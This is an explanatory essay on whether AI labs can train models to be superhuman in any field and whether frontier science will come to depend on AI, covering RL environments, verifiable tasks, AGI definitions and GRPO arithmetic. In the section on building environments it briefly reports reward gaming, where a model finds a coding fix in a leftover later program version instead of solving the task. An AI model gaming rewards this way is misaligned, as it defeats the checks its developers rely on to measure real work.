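# Whether AI can be made superhuman at any task people care about, and whether frontier science will need it

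## The claim and the background needed to judge it

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Companies train them first on text and then on tasks. The companies leading this work, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories. Many of the people who build these models, and many of the scientists who use them, expect that AI can be made superhuman at any task people care about, that frontier science will need such AI, or both.

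The training claim is that a frontier laboratory can make AI superhuman, meaning better than the best humans, in any field it chooses to invest in, given enough computing power, data and practice on scored tasks. The dependence claim is that frontier science, meaning research that aims at results nobody yet has, will soon need AI. Under this claim, a group working without AI would fall behind or miss some results altogether.

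### Who expects what

In *The Paradigm* (jbetker, 2025), the machine-learning engineer James Betker observed that many of the best-known AI systems of the past decade were built the same way, by gathering data on a large scale and then using reinforcement learning to improve performance towards a goal. He expected it to become clear over the following decade that only two obstacles remain to building systems "that solve any task of interest". Engineers have to let the model interact with the world in enough detail for the task, and find a robust way to measure whether it did the task well. He called both problems extremely hard, so his claim is bolder about what the method can achieve than about how soon.

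In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave 90% odds that within ten years there will be what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He assigns about half of the remaining 10% to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

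Other heads of laboratories talk mostly about what AI will do for science. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects several of their forecasts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a golden era of discovery within ten years, Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine to fit into five or ten, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted "the discovery of all of physics". The MIT group is "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of these claims. All three men see unreleased models before anyone else, so their forecasts are well informed, but they also sell models and so have a stake in what they predict. Not everyone at the laboratories agrees with them. At a physics meeting that Physics World covered in March 2026, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, argued that asking good questions is the essence of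 physics and that so far only humans can do it.

Some working scientists also make versions of the dependence claim. The theoretical physicist Steve Hsu (2026) said in the summer that most of the researchers he knows use AI models every day, and that he knows of departments that have discussed admitting fewer PhD students because professors get so much done with AI. In a conversation with Thomas Fink, who directs the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, Hsu described what he called the extreme view, in which AI produces most of the best results in five, ten or twenty years and the problem for humans is to understand them. Fink enjoys using ChatGPT on his own proofs, but he doubts that AI can identify which directions in mathematics will be fruitful.

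Either claim could be true without the other. Even if AI laboratories can train AI to surpass every living theorist, quantum gravity, the attempt to join quantum theory with Einstein's account of gravity, might still wait decades for an experiment. A laboratory might also prefer to spend its money on software or finance. If the training claim is false and AI never learns to choose a good problem, scientists could still come to need it for calculation, as they came to need computers. MIT FutureTech points out that the use of AI models across the sciences has grown almost exponentially for well over a decade, so much of the growth came before any general-purpose model was worth using in research.

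Whether AI will replace scientists is a further question. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, drew much attention with remarks in *Quanta Magazine* about AI matching the top theorists. The physics blogger 4gravitons responded with *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), claiming no special insight into whether the technology is close. As the title indicates, the blogger thinks the timing depends on something other than technology.

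### How capable AI was in December 2026

Impressions of AI that are even a year old are out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and on 6 October it released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers that settle over 300 open problems. On 20 November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. These dates come from *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from a single prompt, at an average cost of under $3 each. Each calculation would take a leading expert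 about a day. AI also writes most of the code at the laboratories, perhaps 90% or more by Hsu's estimate. But 虎嗅网 could not name a major physics discovery that AI had led. In *Is Physics Dead?* (2026), the physicist John Sous found in September that during a research project the best models still drift, lose track of earlier work and often fail to identify the next step worth taking.

### How laboratories train a model

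Training begins with **pretraining**, in which the model learns to predict text. Given the first five words of "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius", the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. If "Celsius" gets a probability of 0.25, the model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The training program then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make "Celsius" more likely. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. The program repeats this over trillions of word fragments from a very wide range of text. The model also picks up some abilities that no one aimed for. Amodei recalled to Patel that around the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, one could type in a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, and the model would continue the pattern by doing a rough linear regression.

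**Reinforcement learning** comes on top of that. The model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that score well. For example, if the task is to write a program that sorts a list of names, the model might make eight attempts, three of which pass a software test. Training then makes the choices that led to those three more likely and the choices that led to the other five less likely.

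Much of the training claim rests on Betker's explanation of what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people wrote. Eventually the model makes a mistake that no human author would have made, and its training text contains no example of how to recover. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own mistakes, and attempts that recover from them earn reward. Betker says this is why reasoning models tend to break off with a "but" or a "maybe" and go back over earlier steps. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the major recent gains in capability to the growing amount of computing power that laboratories use for reinforcement learning, though pretraining also continues to improve.

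In reinforcement learning, a model practises in an **RL environment**, which is a set of tasks together with the tools to attempt them and a way of scoring the attempts. A small one might contain a spreadsheet of a company's invoices, an instruction to find the one that a supplier billed twice, the ability to open and edit cells, and a script that compares the model's answer with the right row. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, described a much larger one called SimWorld, in which university researchers used a video-game engine to build a simulated world with physical and social rules where AI agents can train. Amodei says that Anthropic builds environments in the hope that practice on many tasks will improve the model on tasks it never practised, not to cover every skill one by one.

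There is a trade in all this. Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments to the leading laboratories, has advertised a salary of $300,000 a year for someone to invent puzzles that language models cannot yet solve. (The advertisement ran on Hsu's own podcast, and he describes people at the company as friends, which is worth remembering when he reports on how well the method works.)

**Licensed data** is data that a laboratory pays to use or pays experts to create. Examples include a publisher's archive of textbooks and a postdoc's written solution to a quantum mechanics problem, including the false starts and why they were abandoned. Hsu describes a cottage industry of professors, postdocs and other scientists with PhDs who prepare material like the postdoc's solution.

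**Synthetic data** comes from a program or a model. For example, a computer algebra system such as Mathematica can differentiate x sin x to get sin x + x cos x. Reversed, the pair is an integration exercise with a known answer, and the program can produce millions of such pairs. Hsu names Mathematica and the proof language Lean as natural sources. Still, he thinks most of the training data behind recent progress in mathematics and physics depended heavily on people, and he treats a fully synthetic supply as something for the future.

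In Hsu's account, engineers pick a weakness, pay for data that addresses it, train on that data and move on to the next, in what he calls a "brute force-ish" way. People at the laboratories tell him that the rate of improvement is not slowing, although he allows that the process could stall later. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that models seem to him stronger in some areas, such as optimization, and he suspects that optimization experts at OpenAI generated a lot of data and guided the models. If so, this is a small example of the training claim that ability follows investment. But Hsu says he does not know his account to be true, and Litt is offering an impression. The leading American laboratories publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders mostly have to infer it.

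### Tasks with a checker and tasks without one

In the sorting example, the reward came from a software test. A procedure like this, which checks whether an answer is right, is called a checker. A task is verifiable if a checker can score answers cheaply, quickly and with few errors. It is non-verifiable if no such checker exists, which can happen because people disagree about what success is, success takes years to appear, or measuring it costs too much. Betker's second obstacle and Amodei's remaining doubt are both about non-verifiable tasks.

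Few things are as verifiable as a proof in Lean, a programming language in which one writes a theorem and its proof as code and a computer checks every step against the rules of logic. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and shows that their sum is 2(m + n). If the proof omits a step that Lean cannot fill in, the check fails. Checking a short proof can take seconds, so a model can make thousands of attempts and receive a reliable score for each. The start-up Harmonic has built its business on this. *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, published by its investor Sequoia Capital, explains that because Lean checks proofs objectively, reinforcement learning can run through its cycles much faster than in fields where the reward is unclear. In principle, Lean can check long proofs too. 凤凰网's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*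 (2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of code, all checked by machine. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended and whether the theorem was worth proving, because Lean cannot establish either.

Whether a drug works in patients is a different case, because almost everyone agrees on what success would be and medicine has an accepted test for it, the randomised trial. But each trial needs many patients and takes a long time. Suppose that 10% of untreated patients have a heart attack within five years and that a new drug would cut this to 8%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs roughly 3,200 patients in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it has to follow them for the full five years. The result is one noisy score for one drug, while reinforcement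 learning would need thousands of scores. A laboratory can train a model on a quicker substitute, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein in a test tube, but the model then becomes good at finding molecules that bind, and many of those do nothing for patients. So a drug's effect is non-verifiable for the purposes of training, even though the question has a true answer and a trial is a known way to find it.

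It is hard to determine whether a scientist chose the right research programme. Sous argues that the hardest part of physics is mostly deciding which calculations matter and which form of a question to tackle. He gives the example of Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields. A direct calculation would have had to follow a vast number of interacting electrons, which no computer could do. Laughlin instead guessed the form of the answer from its symmetry and its limiting behaviour, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. We can judge his decision in hindsight, but when he made it there was nothing to judge it against, and nobody will ever know what the same effort would have produced elsewhere.

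Fink shows how deep the difficulty goes in mathematics. He borrows a definition from the mathematician G. H. Hardy, on which a good theorem is one that later mathematicians can use as a stepping stone to more good theorems. Because the definition refers to itself, scoring a theorem today would require the scores of theorems that nobody has written yet, and those depend on later ones still. Fink thinks AI is bad at this kind of problem. He asked Hsu, the more optimistic of the two, whether AI could build mathematics upon mathematics in a meaningful direction on its own. Hsu answered that it could not yet, but that it might within his lifetime.

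## What "superhuman at anything we care about" could mean

### Two readings of "anything"

Fink asked Hsu whether AI could build mathematics on its own, meaning a mathematician's whole job, from choosing a direction to proving the theorems. The claim that AI can be trained to be superhuman is usually about smaller tasks, and the phrase "superhuman at anything" covers both. On the weaker reading, for each task people choose, someone can train a system that beats humans at it. On the stronger reading, a single system beats humans at all of those tasks.

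The chess program Stockfish beats every human player. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists can. Neither can do the other's task. If every task had its own specialized superhuman system, the weaker reading would be true, but the stronger one could still be false.

Betker's argument applies to one task at a time. If a model has an environment where it can practise a task, and there is a robust way to score it, reinforcement learning should make the model superhuman at that task. Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind made a similar point in a talk summarised in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026). As long as a reward measures progress, the agent can find any solution that earns it, including solutions no human would think to try. Hsu's account of engineers buying data for one weakness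 after another also fits this task-by-task approach. So the argument most directly supports the weaker reading, and only for tasks that somebody can score. Raileanu's view is that in science, the actual work is deciding what counts as progress on an open question, and no reward function provides that.

The stronger reading also assumes that training on new tasks doesn't damage performance on old ones, and that training carries over to tasks it didn't include. A laboratory could try to avoid the damage by putting a thousand specialist models behind one chat window, with a program that sends each request to the right specialist. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would count that as one system, because they propose, in the Google DeepMind framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, to test a system whole, with its built-in tools and modules. But the arrangement only covers tasks that somebody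 thought of beforehand. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in the earlier Google DeepMind paper *Position*, point out that nobody can list every task a sufficiently general intelligence could do, so they treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality. Research involves many tasks that nobody has listed, and many of these need two specialties at once.

It is also hard to tell how close a system has come to the stronger reading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that "all tasks at expert level" is a coherent goal even if abilities develop unevenly, but that a system that beats humans in 80% of domains may be very near it or very far away. The remaining fifth would hardly matter to scientists if it were mostly laundry and wine tasting, but it would affect their work every day if it included choosing which problem to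 work on.

### Better than whom, and in what way

Whether AI is superhuman at medical diagnosis depends on which doctors it is compared with and what help they have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists a result in which an AI system beat doctors on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctors were generalists working without a search engine, and a specialist with a library and a colleague to consult might have done much better. The result also comes from a preprint by the system's vendor.

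Google DeepMind's two papers compare AI systems with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in it. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. That suits their aim of mapping ordinary human thinking, but it would be a poor comparison for frontier science. If one adult in 50,000 does research mathematics, a sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of including even one research mathematician, so a system could beat everyone in the sample at mathematics and still be worse than any mathematics professor. Burnell and colleagues accept the general point, and would want further scrutiny before concluding much even from a system at the 99th percentile on every ability they test.

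*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human" is not a fixed standard, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. This is a fair objection to claims of human-level performance that don't specify a comparison group, but specifying one mostly answers it.

Comparing a model with a whole field is harder, as one of Hsu's examples shows. A model has read everything, so it can take a technique from one area of mathematics and use it in a distant one. The result looks amazing to a specialist in the first area, but once specialists from both areas have studied it, they may decide that it was a straightforward combination of things already in the literature. Hsu thinks this describes a result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which in the summer he called perhaps the most celebrated piece of mathematics produced autonomously by a model. The model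 did something no individual specialist had done, but two specialists might have managed it if they had happened to talk, so it is less clear that the model outdid the field.

The people in a comparison also need time and tools. Burnell and colleagues would give them the same instructions, answer format and external tools as the AI system. Morris and colleagues leave the choice of tools more open, but note that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative, because real drivers have them. By the same reasoning, an AI physicist should be compared with a human physicist who has Mathematica, a literature search and perhaps last year's AI model. AI would beat physicists who have none of these much sooner, but that result would matter much less.

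"Better" can also mean different things. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's later book, separates speed, numbers and quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary for a reading group, gives the example of a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The mathematician Terence Tao, in remarks that appear in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, describes an advantage in numbers: applying 20 techniques to each of 1,000 open problems to see which ones get solved. That is 20,000 attempts, none of which has to be better than a competent mathematician's. AI can also be better by being cheaper, as GPT-6 Astra was on its physics calculations.

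Reliability is easy to misjudge, because small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a system does each step of a task correctly 97% of the time, the task has 20 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. If errors strike independently, the chance of finishing correctly is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

or about 54%. At 100 steps it is under 5%. To finish the 20-step task 90% of the time, the system would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. In general the chance is (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per step and n the number of steps. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has used this formula to argue that language models are unsuited to long tasks.

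LeCun's formula leaves out recovery from mistakes. Suppose a human expert gets each step right only 95% of the time, but notices nine out of ten mistakes and can then try the step once more. Each step now succeeds about 99.3% of the time, and the whole task about 86% of the time. The expert makes more mistakes at each step than the AI system, but completes the task far more often than the system's 54%. If the system also notices four out of five of its own mistakes and gets one more try, its success rate on the whole task rises to 87%. According to Betker, reinforcement learning teaches this skill and imitation does not, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

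A checker for the finished task helps too. If each attempt has a 54% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 98% chance of including at least one success, which the checker can identify. Without a checker, the user has five answers and no easy way to tell which are right.

### Four published definitions

The best-known definitions settle these matters differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). Morris and colleagues set out a series of levels, with artificial superintelligence at the top. In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues proposed replacing the idea of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

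| Definition | Whom the system must beat | At which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | The best human brains, by a wide margin | Practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills |
| Artificial superintelligence (Morris and colleagues) | 100% of humans | Most cognitive tasks; physical ones are optional |
| AGI (OpenAI) | "Humans", without saying which | Most economically valuable work |
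| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Humans, once the system has learned the task | Any task humans can do, and useful tasks they cannot |

The words "most" and "practically every" allow exceptions. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still be very bad at choosing research problems, since few people earn their living that way. Bostrom's definition leaves less room for this because it explicitly includes scientific creativity.

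Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They can do things no individual can, but they are not single intellects, and they are worse than one person at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. He is therefore comparing superintelligence with individuals, and a system that meets his definition might still fall short of what physicists achieve together. The comparison is a little lopsided, because he allows a superintelligence to be an ensemble of networked computers.

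Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. A system is "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. In 2023 they classed AlphaFold and Stockfish as superhuman narrow systems, but rated general language models only "emerging", the lowest grade of AI. The weaker reading of "anything" requires superhuman narrow systems that together cover every task people care about, while the stronger reading requires a superhuman general system.

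A scale with only two levels of generality is rather coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise such a scale and prefer five levels, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Even a finer scale can mislead if a system's strong abilities mask its weak ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, measures AI against a well-educated adult and calls this masking "capability contortions". For example, a model that cannot retain what it learned yesterday may seem fine as long as someone keeps pasting in yesterday's notes.

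### The argument for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the stronger reading as a goal. They think human intelligence is specialised, and that people call it general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history but plays much worse than a program that is not especially hard to write. In their view, evolution specialised humans in the skills they needed to survive in the physical world, such as moving about, and Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

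They also argue that specialists should outperform generalists when resources are limited. The No Free Lunch theorem, a result in the theory of learning and optimisation, implies that no single method works best on every possible problem. Spreading a fixed energy budget over more tasks leaves less for each. Training one model on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer, because the tasks compete for the model's capacity or require conflicting changes to its parameters. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem. They conclude that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for different AIs, and that the right measure is how fast a system learns a new task.

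When LeCun made the claim about humans in late 2025, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time, memory or data, and that within real limits humans can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn without limits, while his critics are describing what it learns within them. Neither point shows whether one AI system can surpass people across the tasks people have.

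On that question, the case for specialisation is weaker than it looks. The No Free Lunch theorem covers all possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern, whereas the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Physics, programming and accounting, for example, all use arithmetic and written instructions. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share structure. The argument from limited budgets assumes that the specialist and the generalist have the same budget, but a laboratory may be willing to spend far more on a model it can sell to everyone than on one it can sell only to protein chemists. Some of the best general models also contain specialised parts and send each input to the relevant ones. Goldfeder and colleagues count this in their favour, and it does support specialisation inside a system, but it isn't evidence that laboratories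 have to build separate systems.

Outside reaction to the paper has been mixed. Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* welcomed it as a much-needed change of direction for the industry, after one of the paper's co-authors got in touch. A March 2026 blog post, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence: Immediate Thoughts*, accepts that human intelligence is specific but disagrees with the paper about specialisation.

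The proposal is useful for the training claim because it shifts the focus from doing tasks to learning them. A system that could learn any task quickly would satisfy the weaker reading and go some way towards the stronger one, since a new task would no longer need a new engineering project. Goldfeder and colleagues fault OpenAI's definition because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but their own measure has a similar problem. Someone has to choose the tasks on which to time the system's learning, and they include tasks beyond human ability only if those tasks have "utility", which they say they have not yet defined.

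### Who chooses the tasks

In practice, the laboratories and their customers mostly decide what "we care about" means for the training claim, because a laboratory builds environments for work it expects to sell or use itself. The tests have a similar slant. OpenAI's GDPval, which measures how useful models are at work, has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, and Kourabi and Patel note that OpenAI picked the occupations from sectors that each make up more than 5% of the economy. This rule excludes smaller sectors, however much people value their work.

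OpenAI's charter includes the same preference for economic value in its definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that economic value is appealing because it can be measured, but they object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price, and they want tests to include tasks with social or artistic value. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions a definition that sets the threshold at $100 billion in profit. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Altman's new principles for the company deal less with a future AGI and more with the present.

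Much of science is work that hardly anyone pays for, such as repeating somebody else's experiment, cataloguing the mosses of one valley or proving a theorem that matters to thirty people. Other scientists still rely on this work. If the training claim means "superhuman at anything with a market", it could come true without AI becoming superhuman at these tasks. AI might still get better at them if practice on paid work carries over, which is another reason carry-over matters so much. Google DeepMind's levels would not settle the issue either, because *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the choice of benchmarks, the certification and any later revision all remain linked to the institution that wrote the scheme.

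People may also want to keep some tasks for themselves, whatever AI can do. In OpenAI's June plan, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". This could be a forecast that AI will remain worse than people at such decisions, or a view about who ought to make them. Only the forecast bears on whether AI can be superhuman, since a community can vote on its research agenda even if a machine would choose a more productive one.

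### How much room there is above us

Some tasks may leave little room for improvement. Noughts and crosses is the clearest case, since a careful child can play it perfectly and even the best machine can only draw against the child. The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks ordinary judgement might be a bit like this. He says that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person on where to get lunch or which films are best. Smith suggests that AI may therefore never get much better at such things than the most thoughtful people. He points out that AI models have improved greatly at mathematics and coding, while the basic chatbot does not seem much more intelligent than before.

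Suppose a friend is choosing between two cafés for your lunch, and how much you enjoy the meal depends partly on things nobody can know in advance, such as a noisy party at the next table. Guessing would pick the better café 50% of the time, and suppose even a perfect adviser would pick it only 75% of the time. If a thoughtful friend gets 70%, the friend has already achieved four-fifths of the possible improvement over guessing, and a superintelligence can add at most five percentage points. Smith's idea seems right for tasks with a ceiling like this.

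But the ceiling depends on what the adviser knows. It might rise from 75% to 85% if the adviser had a record of every meal you have enjoyed and knew what was delivered to each kitchen that morning. Films support Smith's argument less well than lunch does, because a recommendation service can draw on the choices of millions of viewers, which no friend can do.

Carlsen's chess is also a reason for caution. Before strong chess programs existed, people could easily have supposed that a world champion played nearly as well as possible. Our inability to imagine better judgement is weak evidence that none exists. This hardly matters for lunch, since an improvement the eater never notices is worth little. It matters more in research, where the consequences of a judgement show up later whether or not anyone recognised it as good at the time. Laughlin's choice of approach to the fractional quantum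 Hall effect turned out to be much better than a direct calculation, and nothing suggests that he was near the limit of how good such choices can be.

Missing data imposes a stricter limit. After ten tosses of a roughly fair coin, an estimate of how often it lands heads will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and no amount of intelligence can extract more information from those ten tosses alone. In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, Smith bets that AI science will face no new limits and only some of those that human science faces, including sparse data. AI might still help by proposing a better experiment or finding a relevant old dataset, but someone then has to get the data.

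AI can still beat people at the same tasks by being faster or cheaper. For example, a system that picks lunch no better than your friend can do it for a billion people at once. Smith thinks AI is already superintelligent for roughly this reason, since it combines near-human reasoning with a computer's memory and speed.

### Four senses in which science might need AI

"Need" is as ambiguous as "superhuman". In the mildest sense, it means that AI is useful. Without it, the work would be slower or duller, but it would still get done and nobody would have to leave the field. The researchers Hsu knows who use models to check calculations and search the literature need AI at least in this sense, and the models do not have to be superhuman to help them.

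A stronger sense is competitive, meaning that researchers without AI lose jobs, grants or priority to researchers who have it. This can happen even if science as a whole goes no faster. For example, two groups might each publish four papers a year and compete for a grant that goes to the group with more papers. If one starts using AI and publishes eight, the other has to follow. Once both publish eight, their chances are equal again, and whether anyone has learned more depends on what is in the extra papers.

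AI is indispensable if some results cannot be obtained without it. Smith's example of a machine doing what people could not is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s mathematicians reduced the problem to a very large number of cases and had a computer check them. The computer was not AI, so the example shows only that mathematics can require a machine. Claims that AI is indispensable also usually depend on an unstated deadline. Altman and Pachocki, for example, write that OpenAI will need AI systems to make "sufficient progress" on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. They mean progress that keeps up with AI's growing abilities, though people might manage on their own if they had a century.

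Finally, AI might be sufficient, meaning that science could continue without human scientists. Being sufficient and being indispensable are different properties, and neither implies the other. Astronomers can't find distant galaxies without telescopes, but telescopes can't do astronomy on their own. AI, in turn, could be capable of a whole research programme that people could also complete, only more slowly. Even if AI were sufficient, no one would have to dismiss the scientists. Morris and colleagues stress that greater ability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't determine how much people should grant.

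The dependence claim is that a group without AI would fall behind or miss some results altogether. It combines the competitive sense with indispensability. The competitive sense only requires AI to be good and cheap enough to give its users an edge. Indispensability requires AI to beat people at something, though speed or breadth may be enough. Sufficiency requires much more, because an AI system, or a collection of them, would have to do every part of research at least adequately, including the parts nobody knows how to score.

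## The laboratories' case that focused training can reach any field

Laboratories train a model on one kind of work until the model does it well, then move on to another, rather than trying to teach it all of research at once. Their case that this approach can reach any field is that it has worked wherever they have seriously tried it, and that nothing in it is specific to the fields they tried first.

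### From a field to an environment

Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at the start-ups that build RL environments for them. One founder said laboratories favour work that is valuable and easy to quantify. Mathematics and coding came first, and demand was growing fast for office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

Suppose a laboratory chooses company tax as the field to train its model in. The pretrained model was trained on a lot of text about tax law but makes mistakes on real returns, so the laboratory hires accountants, often through a firm such as Mercor or Surge. According to Kourabi and Patel, experts like these design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score attempts, and some also grade the model's attempts by hand. Good experts are expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400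 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for lawyers in October.

Engineers then build the environment. For company tax, it might be a working copy of an accounting program, filled with an invented firm's records, and a script that compares the model's finished return with the accountant's. One copy of a program like Excel can support hundreds of tasks. The script is harder to get right, because training reinforces whatever earns reward, including cheating. For example, a model given a coding task can sometimes find the fix in a later version of the program, which the builders forgot to remove. Raising the score without doing the task better is called reward gaming. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward gaming as the most important quality of an environment.

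### What a model learns from a group of attempts

During training, the model attempts each task several times, and the training program compares the attempts with one another. A common way to do this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An attempt that earns reward r gets an advantage A:

A = (r − m) / s

Here m is the mean reward for the group of attempts at that task, and s is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. Training makes the choices in that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the effect is stronger the further A is from zero.

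If the model attempts one tax return eight times and gets it right twice, earning 1 for each correct return and 0 for each wrong one, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 for each correct attempt and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

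But the group needs at least one success. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that task. The same happens if all eight succeed. Now suppose the task is so hard that the model solves it only 0.1% of the time. The chance that a group of eight contains a success is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.008

or about 0.8%, so more than 99 groups in 100 teach nothing. Bigger groups help less than one might hope. With 64 attempts, the chance is still only about 6%.

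Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* illustrates what this costs with 64 attempts at a long task, each using 500,000 tokens (word fragments) at $15 per million, for a total of $480. At a success rate of 0.1%, a laboratory would spend about $7,700 for each group of 64 attempts that contains a success, compared with about $660 at 2%. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

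So a laboratory has to get a model to succeed at least occasionally before training on famous open problems can make it superhuman. One way is to have an expert write a full solution and train the model to imitate it. This can work with a single good example because it doesn't require comparing attempts. Another way is to start with easier tasks of the same kind and raise the difficulty as the model improves. For a problem that nobody has solved, the laboratory has to use the second way because there is no solution to imitate.

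### Making harder tasks, and starting again

Software can produce much of the supply of coding tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that starts from about 450,000 proposed changes to programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. It keeps a change as a task only if at least one test fails before the programmer's fix, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and the fix breaks nothing else. Fewer than one in twenty pass these and other filters, leaving 21,336 tasks. Another project, SWE-smith, creates tasks by putting bugs into working programs. It can also combine several small bugs into one harder task that spans many files.

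Hsu describes how to do this for symbolic mathematics. A program like Mathematica follows known procedures and rarely makes mistakes, so a laboratory can use it to produce "an almost infinite amount of training data". Each problem can be a chain of fairly easy steps, such as differentiating an expression, substituting the result into an equation and solving for x, and longer chains are harder. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete 5 steps about 59% of the time, 20 steps about 12% and 35 steps about 2.5%. The laboratory can lengthen the chains as the model improves, so that the problems stay hard but solvable, without paying anyone to write them.

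Hsu believes that laboratories did something like this in 2025, because over that year the best models went from unreliable to fairly reliable at the routine calculations physicists do. He expects the same to happen with standard analyses in physical chemistry and molecular biology. The example is good, but it doesn't support the full training claim. Mathematica could already do most of those calculations, so the model mainly caught up with a program, though physicists can ask the model for what they want in ordinary language. Synthetic data can go beyond what the program can solve, because differentiating a known answer may produce an integration problem that Mathematica can't solve. But most questions in molecular biology have no program that can reliably solve them or generate them from known answers.

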